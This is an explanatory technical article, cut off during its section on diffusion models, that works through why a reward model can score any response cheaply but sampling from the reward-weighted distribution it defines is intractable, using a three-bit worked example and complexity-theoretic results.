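# Why reward models can score any response but cannot sample from the distribution they define

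## What does a reward model compute, and what distribution does it define?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a complete response and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers train a reward model on human judgements and then use its rewards to adjust a language model. The rewards also define a probability distribution over responses. Exponentiating the reward of every possible response and dividing each result by the total gives each response a probability that rises with its reward. A program that drew responses from this distribution would mostly write what the human judges like. A reward model can score any text that already exists, but drawing new text from the distribution is a separate task that usually takes far more computation.

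### How a language model writes

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. At each step the network takes the prompt x and the tokens so far as input and computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The computer draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The response is complete when the computer draws the end symbol, which is also an entry in the vocabulary.

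The probability of a whole response y, with tokens y_1 to y_T, is the product of the probabilities of the single draws:

p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(end | x, y_1 … y_T)

In *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a model writes "The", then "best", then stops, with probabilities 0.04, 0.13 and 0.22. The string "The best" therefore has probability 0.001144, the product of these three. They call such a model locally normalised because it normalises probabilities at each step, over the vocabulary alone. If the probabilities at every step sum to one, the probabilities of all possible responses do too, so nobody has to add them up.

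The exception is a model that gives some probability to sequences that never end. Cotterell and colleagues imagine a coin that lands heads or tails with equal chance on the first toss. After heads, it lands heads forever, while after tails, each further step ends the sequence with probability one half. The infinite sequence of heads therefore has half of the probability, and the finite strings share the other half. Practical systems cap the length of a response, which removes the problem.

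A small example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and responses of exactly three tokens, so there are eight possible responses and no end symbol is needed. Suppose the reference model (the language model before any fine-tuning on rewards) generates 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each at each position. Every response then has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

### How a network learns to score

Most reward models are language models with a different last layer. In the standard design that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, a small linear layer converts the network's internal vector at the last token of the response into one number. The network processes the entire response before it returns this score.

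The training data usually consist of comparisons. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the reason: a rater may be unable to decide whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is better. To get from comparisons to numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

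Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, gives it exactly 90%. If judges in the three-bit example prefer 111 to any other string nine times out of ten and are indifferent among the other seven, a reward of ln 9 for 111 and 0 for every other string reproduces their preferences.

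Training minimises the average of −log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the recorded comparisons, where y_w is the winner and y_l is the loser. This is logistic regression on reward differences. The loss is large when the network scores the loser above the winner and close to zero when it scores the winner much higher.

Bradley-Terry is an assumption about judges, and it can fail. Suppose judges prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each by nine to one. No three rewards can reproduce that cycle. Training still assigns each response a reward, but the values depend on which pairs the developers collected. If all pairs are equally common, the rewards are equal, but if C almost never appears, A's reward is about ln 9 higher than B's. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever no Bradley-Terry model captures the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends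 on the distribution of responses used in the comparisons. Any distribution built from that reward therefore depends on it too.

Even where the formula holds, comparisons determine only the differences between rewards for the same prompt. Adding the same constant c(x) to every reward for a prompt x leaves r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) unchanged, and so every predicted preference too. Each prompt's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a raw score of 3 has no meaning on its own. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers often shift the rewards so that they average zero. The data do determine the scale, however. Doubling all rewards in the three-bit example would raise the predicted preference for 111 from 90% to 98.8%, which contradicts the judges' choices.

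Some rewards don't come from human comparisons. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a checker, which is a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. It returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Everything below applies to these rewards as a special case.

### Two meanings of "the reward distribution"

Fine-tuning turns the reference model π_ref into a new model, the policy π, and developers need a measure of how far it has moved. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over responses,

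KL(p || q) = sum over y of p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y)),

which is the average, over responses drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when p and q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is infinite if p gives weight to a response that q rules out. The order matters: KL(p || q) and KL(q || p) are in general different numbers.

The phrase "reward distribution" can refer to either of two objects, which differ in whether the reference model appears. The reward-only distribution leaves it out:

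p(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / (sum over all y' of exp(r(x, y')/β))

Here β is a positive number that controls how sharply probability rises with reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, present exponentiating and renormalising as the simple way to turn a reward into a distribution. They then multiply by the reference model, which gives the target distribution:

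π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

The normalising constant Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. In the Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues, the reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the target is the posterior. They separate the modelling problem of choosing such a distribution from the inference problem of sampling from it. The target is also the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, reward minus β times KL(π || π_ref), which is why "reward distribution" refers to the target in most work on language models. For example, *FlowRL* (2025) uses the term for a target with a reference model and a learned estimate of Z(x). Its β multiplies the reward, so it corresponds to 1/β here.

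The three-bit example, with β = 1, makes the arithmetic visible:

| Response | π_ref | Reward | exp(reward) | π_ref × exp(reward) | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1/8 | ln 9 | 9 | 9/8 | 9/16 |
| each of the other seven | 1/8 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| sum over all eight | 1 | | 16 | Z = 2 | 1 |

The probability of the string 111 rises from 12.5% to 56.25%, and that of every other string falls from 12.5% to 6.25%. In natural logarithms, KL(π* || π_ref) is about 0.54 and KL(π_ref || π*) is about 0.42. Because the reference model is uniform, the reward-only distribution is the same as the target, with probability 9/16 for 111 and 1/16 for each other string. With a non-uniform reference model the two would differ, because the target adjusts each response's reference probability, so a high-reward response that starts out rare can stay rare. If the reference model generated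 111 only once in a thousand samples, the target probability of 111 would be 0.009/1.008, or about 0.9%, while its reward-only probability would still be 56.25%.

The zero point of the reward is arbitrary and doesn't affect either distribution. Adding c(x) to every reward multiplies both the weights and the normalising sum by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels. Rafailov and colleagues state this result for the target. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) proves it for the version without a reference model, where the set of solutions is finite.

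Multiplying every reward by k changes the distribution in the same way as dividing β by k, because the formulas depend only on the ratio r/β. If the reward of 111 doubles, or β falls to 1/2, the weight of 111 rises from 9 to 81 and its target probability from 56% to 92%. As β grows toward infinity, the target approaches the reference model. As β approaches zero, probability concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference model can produce.

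When the reward comes from a checker, each passing response has its reference probability multiplied by exp(1/β) before normalisation, and failing responses keep theirs. A checker that passes only 111 gives the same table as above if β is 1/ln 9, about 0.455. As β approaches zero, the probability of failing responses also approaches zero, and the distribution approaches the reference model conditional on passing. Korbak and colleagues discuss this limit for a dialogue system that must never curse, where responses containing a curse word get probability zero and all others keep their relative probabilities.

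### Why the reward-only version can fail to exist

In the three-bit example, the reward-only sum has eight terms. Real responses have no natural maximum length, so their sum has infinitely many terms. If the reward never falls below some number −B, every string has a weight of at least exp(−B/β). This is a fixed positive amount, so the sum is infinite. Dividing by it gives every string probability zero, so there is no distribution. Cotterell and colleagues raise the same difficulty for any model that scores whole strings, and add that under certain assumptions no algorithm can decide in general whether such a sum is finite.

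The condition is realistic because most transformers normalise the internal vector that the last layer reads, which keeps the reward between fixed limits whatever the text. An unbounded penalty on length could make the sum finite, but it would have to be severe. A vocabulary of V tokens gives V^n strings of length n, so a reward that depended only on length would have to drop by more than β ln V per token. For V = 100,000 and β = 1, that is about 11.5 points per token. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges would have to prefer a response to one that is a single token longer by odds of more than 100,000 to 1.

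Capping the length makes the sum finite but doesn't make the distribution useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 strings of exactly 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If a reward model's scores span 20 points, then at β = 1 its best response gets about 500 million times the weight of its worst. Even if every good response got the top score and all gibberish got the bottom one, good responses would need to make up about one in 500 million of all strings to match the gibberish in total weight. Their real share is far smaller, because even if a thousand tokens were acceptable at every step, only one string in 10^200 would be good. The gibberish would therefore outweigh the good responses.

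The reference model solves both problems. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference model, so if the reward never exceeds R, Z(x) cannot exceed exp(R/β). Long strings of random tokens keep their weights exp(r/β), but their probabilities under the reference model are so small that they contribute almost nothing to Z(x). The target distribution therefore exists whenever the reward is bounded above and the reference model is a proper distribution over finite strings.

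### The energy-based family

Both distributions belong to an older family. In 1868 Ludwig Boltzmann, studying gases, found that the probability of a state in thermal equilibrium is proportional to exp(−energy/kT), where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Low-energy states are more likely, and cooling makes them more so. Machine learning uses the same form without the physics. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) defines an energy-based model as any distribution of the form exp(−E(y))/Z, where E assigns a number to each configuration y, and Z, the partition function, is the sum or integral that normalises the distribution.

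The reward-only distribution is an energy-based model with energy −r/β. Reward corresponds to negative energy, and β to kT. (Physicists write β for 1/kT, the inverse of its meaning here.) The target is what Dai and Du call a residual energy-based model, a base distribution multiplied by an exponential. Folding the base into the energy gives −r/β − log π_ref. Both forms can express the same distributions, but the residual form is more convenient when a good base distribution is available, such as a trained language model for text.

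*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) compares energy-based models of sequences with token-by-token models. A token-by-token model normalises its probabilities at every step, so its probabilities for whole sequences are also normalised. An energy-based model gives each whole sequence an unnormalised score, which becomes a probability only when divided by the sum of the scores of all sequences. Such a model is easy to specify because any function that scores complete sequences will do, provided that the sum is finite.

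Training a reward model never requires computing this sum, because each comparison in the training data is a draw from a distribution over only two responses. With two candidate responses and β = 1, the reward-only distribution gives y1 the probability exp(r(x, y1)) / (exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2))), which is the Bradley-Terry formula in another form. The normalising sum in this formula has two terms. The distribution over all responses uses the same scores, but its sum has one term for every string a language model could write.

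## Why is it cheap to score a response but expensive to sample one?

Scoring a finished response under the target distribution, up to the constant Z(x), requires the reward and the reference model's probability. Each takes one pass of a network over the finished text. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can process all positions of that text at once. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) explains that in training, a causal mask hides later tokens from each position, so the network can compute every next-token distribution in parallel. The computation needed for scoring also grows moderately with length. According to *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, by Lin, Jaech and colleagues, it grows in proportion to the length for a recurrent network and to the square of the length for a transformer.

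Writing a response is slower than scoring one because each new token depends on the ones before it. A response of 100 tokens takes about 100 passes through the model, one after another. Every language model has to do this, and the amount of computation is manageable. Sampling from the target distribution adds much more computation, which is needed to find the probabilities for each draw.

### The sum behind every token

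Let s be a prefix, meaning the tokens written so far. The target probability that a response begins with s is the sum of the target probabilities of all responses that begin with s. For each of them, π_ref(y | x) is the probability of s times the probability of the rest given s. The first factor is the same throughout, so it comes out of the sum:

π*(response begins with s | x) = π_ref(s | x) × V(s) / Z(x)

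V(s) = sum over all completions of s of π_ref(completion | x, s) × exp(r(x, s + completion)/β)

V(s) is the prefix value, the average of exp(r/β) over the completions that the reference model would write after s. For the empty prefix it equals Z(x). For a complete response nothing remains to average over, and it equals exp(r/β). The probability of a next token t is the probability of beginning with s + t divided by the probability of beginning with s, and Z(x) cancels:

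π*(t | x, s) = π_ref(t | x, s) × V(s + t) / V(s)

These probabilities add up to one because V(s) is the average of V(s + t) over the reference model's next tokens. When we multiply them along a whole response, every V cancels except the first and the last, which leaves the target, π_ref(y | x) × exp(r/β) / Z(x). Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give the same formula in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* and call V a value function.

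In the three-bit example the values along the path to 111 are:

| Prefix | Weights of the possible completions | V | Target probability of writing 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | one 9, seven 1s | 16/8 = 2 | 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4 |
| 1 | one 9, three 1s | 12/4 = 3 | 1/2 × 5/3 = 5/6 |
| 11 | one 9, one 1 | 10/2 = 5 | 1/2 × 9/5 = 9/10 |
| 111 | 9 | 9 | complete |

The product of 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10 is 9/16, the target probability of 111. Any prefix that contains a 0 has V = 1, and the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

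The reward depends on all three bits, but the target distribution already favours 1 over 0 by three to one at the first bit. A program that drew the first two bits from the reference model and used the reward only for the last bit, which completes the response, would produce 111 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 9/10, or 22.5%, instead of the target's 56.25%.

The sums are easy with eight strings, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^100, or about 10^470, responses of exactly 100 tokens. To draw the first token, a program that computed V directly would have to sum over about 10^465 completions for each of the 50,000 candidates. The sums shrink as the response grows, with 2.5 billion responses still possible before the 99th token and 50,000 before the last, but the program has to compute the largest sums first. A computer that had scored a billion billion responses per second since the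 Big Bang would have scored about 4 × 10^35 by now.

If the exact values of V were available, sampling a 100-token response would require at most 5 million of them, one for each vocabulary entry at each step. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) note in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* that, with exact access to V, the computation needed to sample a response grows linearly with its length. They add that computing V exactly is typically intractable, and Rohatgi and colleagues agree.

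A sum with many terms can still be easy to compute. In one example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a string has H random bits, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and β = 1/H. The weight of a string is then e raised to the number of its 1s. Each bit contributes its own factor, so V after h bits is ((1 + e)/2)^(H − h) times e raised to the number of 1s so far. This formula replaces a sum with up to 2^H terms. In general, there is no such formula for a neural reward model, because its score can depend on any combination of tokens.

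Another shortcut is to estimate V by sampling. Since V is an average, a program can sample many completions of the prefix from the reference model and average exp(r/β) over them. The course notes *Sampling and Monte Carlo Methods* state that the accuracy of such an estimate depends on the variance of the quantity and not on the number of dimensions, so a dozen samples may be enough. In the three-bit example, the variance of exp(r) is 7, and 100 completions of the empty prefix estimate Z = 2 with a standard error of about 0.26.

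The method fails when most of the weight belongs to completions that the reference model almost never generates. Suppose the strings in the example had 100 bits, with a weight of 2^100 for the string of all 1s and a weight of 1 for every other string. Z is again almost exactly 2, and half of it comes from a single string that the reference model generates about once in 10^30 samples. An average over a million completions would almost certainly be 1.

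### What a reward model returns for half a response

A reward model can score any sequence of tokens, including half a response. But an ordinary reward model is trained only on finished responses, and nothing in that training makes its score for an unfinished response reflect how the response might continue. The score therefore equals V or its logarithm only by accident.

At best, the network scores the fragment as if it were a finished answer, rather than by how it might continue. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the response so far is "The capital of Australia is". A rater would prefer almost any response that named the city, but the fragment has a high V if the reference model usually continues it with "Canberra".

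V also depends on the reference model and β, neither of which is used to train the reward model. If the reference model wrote 1 with probability 0.9 at each position, V after 11 would be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 instead of 5, even with the same rewards. With the original reference model and β = 1/2, it would be 41.

A network that perfectly predicted the average final reward would still not give V, because V is the average of the exponentials of the rewards. After 11, the average reward is (ln 9)/2, and its exponential is 3, while V is 5. A program that used the exponential of the average reward in place of V, and normalised at each step, would write 111 with probability 43% instead of 56%. The average reward undervalues prefixes that lead to a few excellent responses among many ordinary ones. Developers who want V therefore train a separate network to estimate it from sampled completions.

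### The role of Z

The intractability of the partition function Z only partly explains why sampling is hard. Calculating a probability does require Z. For example, the weight of 111 is 9/8, and we have to divide it by the total weight to get its probability, 9/16. But it is possible to sample without knowing Z. Dai and Du's introduction to energy-based models notes this, though it also gives the common explanation that the intractable partition function makes both sampling and calculating probabilities hard.

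Comparisons between responses don't need Z at all:

π*(y1 | x) / π*(y2 | x) = (π_ref(y1 | x) / π_ref(y2 | x)) × exp((r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))/β)

In the three-bit example, 111 is nine times as probable as 000, whatever the total is. The lecture slides *Unsupervised Learning* point out that the Metropolis algorithm, a standard sampling method, uses only such ratios. It starts from any string and repeatedly proposes to flip one bit chosen at random. If the new string is at least as probable as the current one, the algorithm moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new string's probability divided by the current one's, and stays where it is if the move fails. From 110, a proposal to move to 111 always succeeds. From 111, every proposal succeeds with probability 1/9. In the long run, the algorithm spends 9/16 of its steps at 111, without ever computing Z.

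In the 100-bit version, the program can still compute the same ratios, but they do little to show where the weight is. Any two ordinary strings have a ratio of 1, so the program moves at random until it happens to reach the string of all 1s, which takes on the order of 2^100 steps.

Knowing Z isn't enough to determine which string a sampler should favour. If the reward of ln 9 belonged to 010 instead of 111, Z would still be 2. Eight reward functions of this kind, one for each string, have the same Z but different target distributions, so a program would still have to score the strings one by one until it found the one with the high reward. *Sampling and Monte Carlo Methods* lists the unknown constant as one difficulty of sampling in general, and adds that drawing samples would remain challenging even if the constant were known.

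Golowich and colleagues study programs that can look up approximate prefix probabilities, each correct to within a constant factor. They prove that the number of look-ups such a program needs to sample strings of n bits grows almost as fast as n², even when the program has the exact value of Z. With exact prefix probabilities, n look-ups are enough.

Still, the two problems are closely related, because V(s) is the normalising constant of a smaller problem where s is part of the prompt and only the rest of the response has to be generated. A procedure that computed this constant for every prefix would make sampling easy, since the next-token formula uses these constants. Z alone is not enough because it is the constant for only the empty prefix.

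### How language models avoid the sums

A language model normalises its probabilities one token at a time, so for 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, its sums have only 5 million terms in total. The distribution that the reward model defines has a single normalising sum over all possible responses, and there are about 10^470 of them at that length.

A language model's next-token probabilities also depend on every possible continuation. The chain rule holds for any distribution over strings, so the probability of "of" after a given prefix is the total probability of texts that begin with the prefix followed by "of", divided by the total probability of texts that begin with the prefix. Dai and Du explain how a language model avoids computing these sums. For each candidate token, the network learns to output a number that stands in for the logarithm of the sum over all continuations, so the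 model only has to normalise over the vocabulary.

Pretraining fits next-token probabilities to frequencies in the training text by minimising the average of −log p(next token | prefix), with prefixes taken from the documents rather than from the model's own output. If 30% of the documents that begin with a certain phrase continue with "of", that frequency already counts every way those documents go on after "of". Nobody has a comparable collection of responses drawn from the distribution the reward model defines. The reward model only provides scores, and the score for one response does not summarise the scores of the others.

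After training, the policy uses the same next-token probabilities to score responses and to sample them. Scoring a response takes little compute with either the policy or the reference model, so developers can also compute a reward from the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that response. Some training methods use this reward.

Local normalisation limits what a model can represent. Lin and colleagues observe that most architectures do a bounded or linear amount of work per token, and that for some distributions this is not enough to compute the next-token probabilities. One example is a distribution over strings that consist of a logical formula followed by values that make it true. Such a string is easy to check, but the correct probability that the first value is "true" depends on whether any solution starts that way, and finding out may require solving the formula. The exact next-token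 probabilities exist, as they do for every distribution, but a network of practical size may be unable to compute them. Conversely, any distribution that a locally normalised model can represent also has a globally normalised form, with Z = 1.

### Four families of sequence model

Lin and colleagues include this trade-off in a wider comparison of model families. They call parameters compact if their number grows at most polynomially with the length of the string, and a computation efficient if its running time does. The last column of their table shows which sets of strings a family can single out by giving positive probability to the members and zero to all other strings. P contains the sets that an efficient program can recognise. NP contains the sets for which an efficient program can confirm membership given the right hint, such as the solution to a formula, and the NP-complete sets are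 the hardest of these. Some of the table's entries depend on a widely believed conjecture about NP.

| Model family | Compact parameters | Efficient scoring | Efficient sampling and normalisation | Sets it can single out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive (token by token) | yes | yes | yes | some in P, but not all |
| Energy-based | yes | yes | no | all in P, none that is NP-complete |
| Latent-variable autoregressive | yes | no | yes | all in NP |
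| Lookup | no | yes | yes | any |

The target distribution in the three-bit example is small enough to write out in all four forms. As an autoregressive model, it generates the bits in order. The first bit is 1 with probability 3/4, the second is 1 with probability 5/6 if the first was 1, and the third is 1 with probability 9/10 if the first two were 1. After any 0, each remaining bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. As an energy-based model, it is a list of weights, with 9 for 111 and 1 for each other string.

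A latent-variable model first draws a hidden value and then writes the visible string. For example, a program might toss a hidden fair coin, then write 111 on heads and three random bits on tails. The string 111 then has probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 9/16, and every other three-bit string has probability 1/16. Sampling takes one toss and at most three random bits, but scoring 111 requires adding the contributions from both outcomes of the toss. Scoring becomes intractable when the hidden part is a long text, such as the private reasoning a chatbot writes before its answer. The chatbot produces an answer in one run, but the exact probability of that answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it. Lin and colleagues show that the order matters, because hidden text that comes after the visible text adds nothing to what the model can represent.

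A lookup model stores the next-token probabilities for every incomplete prefix. Sequences of three bits require seven entries, but sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 require about 10^465. Related models used in practice combine a language model with a searchable copy of its training data, which grows only in proportion to the data.

The greater range of energy-based models doesn't guarantee better results. In pilot experiments, Lin and colleagues trained such models with noise-contrastive estimation, which teaches a network to separate real text from generated text and doesn't require computing Z. The models predicted unseen text less well than comparable autoregressive models. The cause could be the architecture, the training method or the optimisation, and the experiments don't show which. Residual energy-based models, which have the same form as the target distribution,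 did improve slightly but consistently on the predictions of their pretrained base language models, across two types of network and three collections of text.

In the table's terms, a reference model reweighted by a reward model is an energy-based model, and a fine-tuned policy is an autoregressive model. Fine-tuning therefore uses an autoregressive model to approximate the energy-based distribution that the developers specified. Lin and colleagues conclude that such approximations will in general be imperfect.

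## Is the difficulty provable, and when does it disappear?

The reward that counts 1s has a short formula for its prefix values, and a neural reward model might also have a shortcut that nobody has found. So a proof that sampling from the target is hard has to rule out every possible shortcut. Several such proofs exist, and they differ in how much information the sampling program has about the reward and the language model.

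### Searching for one string

Suppose a program can obtain the reward of any complete response but cannot inspect the reward model. In the 100-bit example, let the string with a weight of 2^100 be a secret string instead of all 1s. A correct sampler still returns it in about half of its runs. But all wrong guesses get the same score, so each one eliminates only that string. After a billion billion guesses, the chance of having found the secret string is less than one in a trillion. This argument relies on no unproven assumption, and it applies to every method that uses only the scores of complete responses.

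The secret can also be hidden in the language model. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) construct a model that generates strings of D bits. The task is to generate a string with an even number of 1s, which is trivial to check. The model writes the first D − 1 bits at random, then sets the last bit to make the number of 1s odd, or even if those bits match a secret sequence. Only one even string has positive probability, and a program needs on the order of 2^(D−1) calls to the model to find it. Botta and colleagues consider this a plausible obstacle in practice, because language models often behave unpredictably on improbable strings, and long strings tend to be improbable.

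Scores for partial responses don't help if they carry no information about what follows. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) let the sampler request next steps from the language model and scores for any prefix, where a step is a token or a sentence. Their only condition on the scores is that one more step changes the score by at most a factor of L. On every input, the sampler's output distribution must be within a total variation distance of 1/3 of the target, which means that the probability of any set of responses differs by at most 1/3 between the two. The worst-case running time then grows at least in proportion to L^(2T/3) for responses of T steps. With L = 2 and T = 100, this is about 10^20. The proof again makes the sampler search for a secret sequence, here of 2T/3 steps. It assumes that the sampler queries the language model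 at every prefix of a response before returning it, which excludes lucky guesses.

But developers can read the weights of their own reward models, and the search argument doesn't rule out a program that analyses those weights to work out which responses score highly.

### A reward with no secrets

Lin and colleagues prove the difficulty for a scoring rule that is fully known. The proof uses the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. The formula combines its variables with "and", "or" and "not". Checking one assignment is quick, but 100 variables have 2^100 assignments, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

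Their example uses bit strings that consist of a formula followed by values that make it true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Such a string of length n has weight (1/3)^(n+1), and every other string has weight zero. There are 2^n bit strings of length n, so the weights add up to at most 1 and the distribution exists. Computing the weight of any single string is easy.

Now suppose that a model could also compute exact next-token probabilities quickly. We could then use a single probability to test whether a formula F has a solution. We write a new formula G, "A is false, or F is true", where A is a new variable that comes first in the assignment. G always has solutions, because setting A to false satisfies it. If A is true, however, the remaining values must satisfy F. After the text of G, the probability that the next token is 1, meaning that A is true, is therefore positive if F has a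 solution and zero if it has none.

This probability even determines how many solutions F has. All solutions of G have the same length and so the same weight, so if F has n variables and s solutions, the probability of a 1 is s/(s + 2^n). Let F be "B, C and D are true", which only 111 satisfies. Then G has one solution with A true and eight with A false, and the probability is 1/9. If we add "and B is false" to F, no solution remains and the probability is 0.

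The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. A problem is in P/poly if an efficient program can solve it with the help of an advice string that depends only on the input's length and grows at most polynomially with it. For a neural network, the advice corresponds to the trained weights. The advice may take any amount of time to produce, so the theorem also covers models trained with unlimited data and computation. Under this assumption, no family of compact models that compute next-token probabilities quickly can represent the distribution above, or even give positive probability to exactly the same strings. Most complexity theorists accept the assumption because, if it were false, infinitely many complexity classes that seem distinct would coincide.

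The argument so far depends on telling zero from nonzero, but a softmax never returns exactly zero, and a target with finite rewards never excludes a response that the reference model can write. Lin and colleagues prove a further theorem for distributions without zeros. Under the same assumption, there is an easily scored distribution in which every string has positive weight, but no compact and efficient model approximates all of its next-token probabilities to within a constant factor, even if the model can use random numbers. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) restates the finding in terms of rewards: a reward function can be fast to compute and short to write down while its next-token probabilities are NP-hard to approximate.

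*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to a language model with a yes/no filter. The target is the language model's distribution conditional on passing the filter. In their construction, the language model generates a hard problem and a candidate solution, and the filter checks the solution. Both run in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time autoregressive model has the same distribution as the target. This assumption is weaker than that of Lin and colleagues, but it is sufficient because Kim and colleagues consider a single program for all lengths, without advice that grows with the length.

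These theorems apply only to models that write token by token, so some other procedure might still be able to generate the responses. Botta and colleagues prove a result that covers every procedure. In their problem, a string of bits selects numbers from a list of whole numbers, and the string passes if the selected numbers add up to a given total. With the numbers 2, 3 and 4 and a total of 9, only 111 passes. The reference model is uniform, so it is easy to sample from, but a program that could always generate a passing string would solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A sampler for the target could generate passing strings if the reward for passing were large enough. For 100 bits and β = 1, a reward of 100 × ln 2, about 69, gives the passing strings at least half of the target's probability, so a few runs would almost certainly produce one.

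### Simple constraints on complicated models

Sampling can be hard even when the reward only checks length, if the language model is complicated enough. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) describes a model that first writes m random bits, which encode an assignment for a formula with m variables. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model stops. Otherwise it writes one more token before stopping. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, but the probability that the response has exactly m tokens before the end symbol is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m. For a three-variable formula satisfied only by the assignment 111, that probability is 1/8.

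This probability is the normalising constant for the condition "exactly m tokens". Computing it exactly would count the formula's solutions, so the task is #P-hard. Problems in #P involve counting the solutions that an efficient program can check. They are at least as hard as the corresponding NP problems, because the count shows whether any solution exists. Pachet and Roy extend the result to poetic metre, where a line must have a fixed number of syllables, and to filling a gap between two given passages. They observe that language models asked for a line of exactly twelve syllables often miss by one. This is consistent with the theorem, but the models could also be miscounting syllables for more ordinary reasons.

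*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) attributes the difficulty to a lack of structure in both the language model's distribution and the constraint. If tokens were independent, we could look up the probability that a response of a given length ends in "love". With an autoregressive model, we have to sum over all the texts that could come before that word.

### Counting and sampling

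A sampler doesn't need the exact normalising constant, so a theorem about computing the constant doesn't automatically apply to sampling. In 1986, Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani linked the two problems by showing that, for a large class of problems, an efficient program for approximate counting can be used to build one for approximate sampling, and vice versa. Golowich and colleagues apply this theory to language models reweighted by reward, where prefix values take the place of counts.

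The next-token formula turns prefix values into samples. Conversely, Z can be recovered from samples. In the three-bit example, about 3/4 of the samples from the target begin with 1. About 5/6 of those have 1 as their second bit, and about 9/10 of the samples that begin with 11 end in 1. The product of these fractions is 9/16, the probability of 111. The weight of 111, including its reference probability, is 9/8, so Z is 9/8 divided by 9/16, which is 2.

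This method still works in the 100-bit version, where the string of all 1s has a weight of 2^100 and averaging exp(r/β) over samples from the reference model fails. The first three fractions are almost exactly the same as before and the later ones are closer to 1, so a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate all 100. An efficient sampler for the target would therefore also let us estimate Z efficiently, so no such sampler exists where estimating Z is intractable.

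The equivalence requires self-reducibility, meaning that fixing the first part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. For example, estimating the third fraction above requires samples that begin with 11. Generation from a language model has this property if the sampler accepts any prompt and any prefix, because there is still a text to complete and a reward for the result. A sampler that works only for one fixed prompt might not provide the samples needed at later steps.

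Exact counting can be much harder than approximate counting. The permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant without its minus signs, is #P-hard to compute exactly, but fast randomised algorithms approximate it when no entry is negative. So even if a normalising constant is #P-hard to compute, fast approximate sampling may still be possible. In Pachet and Roy's construction, sampling itself is hard because every response of the required length contains a solution to the formula, so a sampler would solve the satisfiability problem.

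### Does a gradient help?

Text changes one whole token at a time, whereas an image can change by arbitrarily small amounts. A smooth reward on images has a gradient, which points in the direction where the reward rises fastest and can guide a sampler. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) analyses how much this helps. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps to generate data. At each noise level σ between 0 and 1, its network computes s_σ(x), the gradient of the log probability density of the noisy data. The target has the same form as for text, with β = 1.

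For a linear reward, r(x) = v·x, sampling is always tractable. The gradient that the sampler needs is

v/√(1 − σ²) + s_σ(x + σ²v/√(1 − σ²)),

so it calls the original network at a shifted point and adds a fixed vector.

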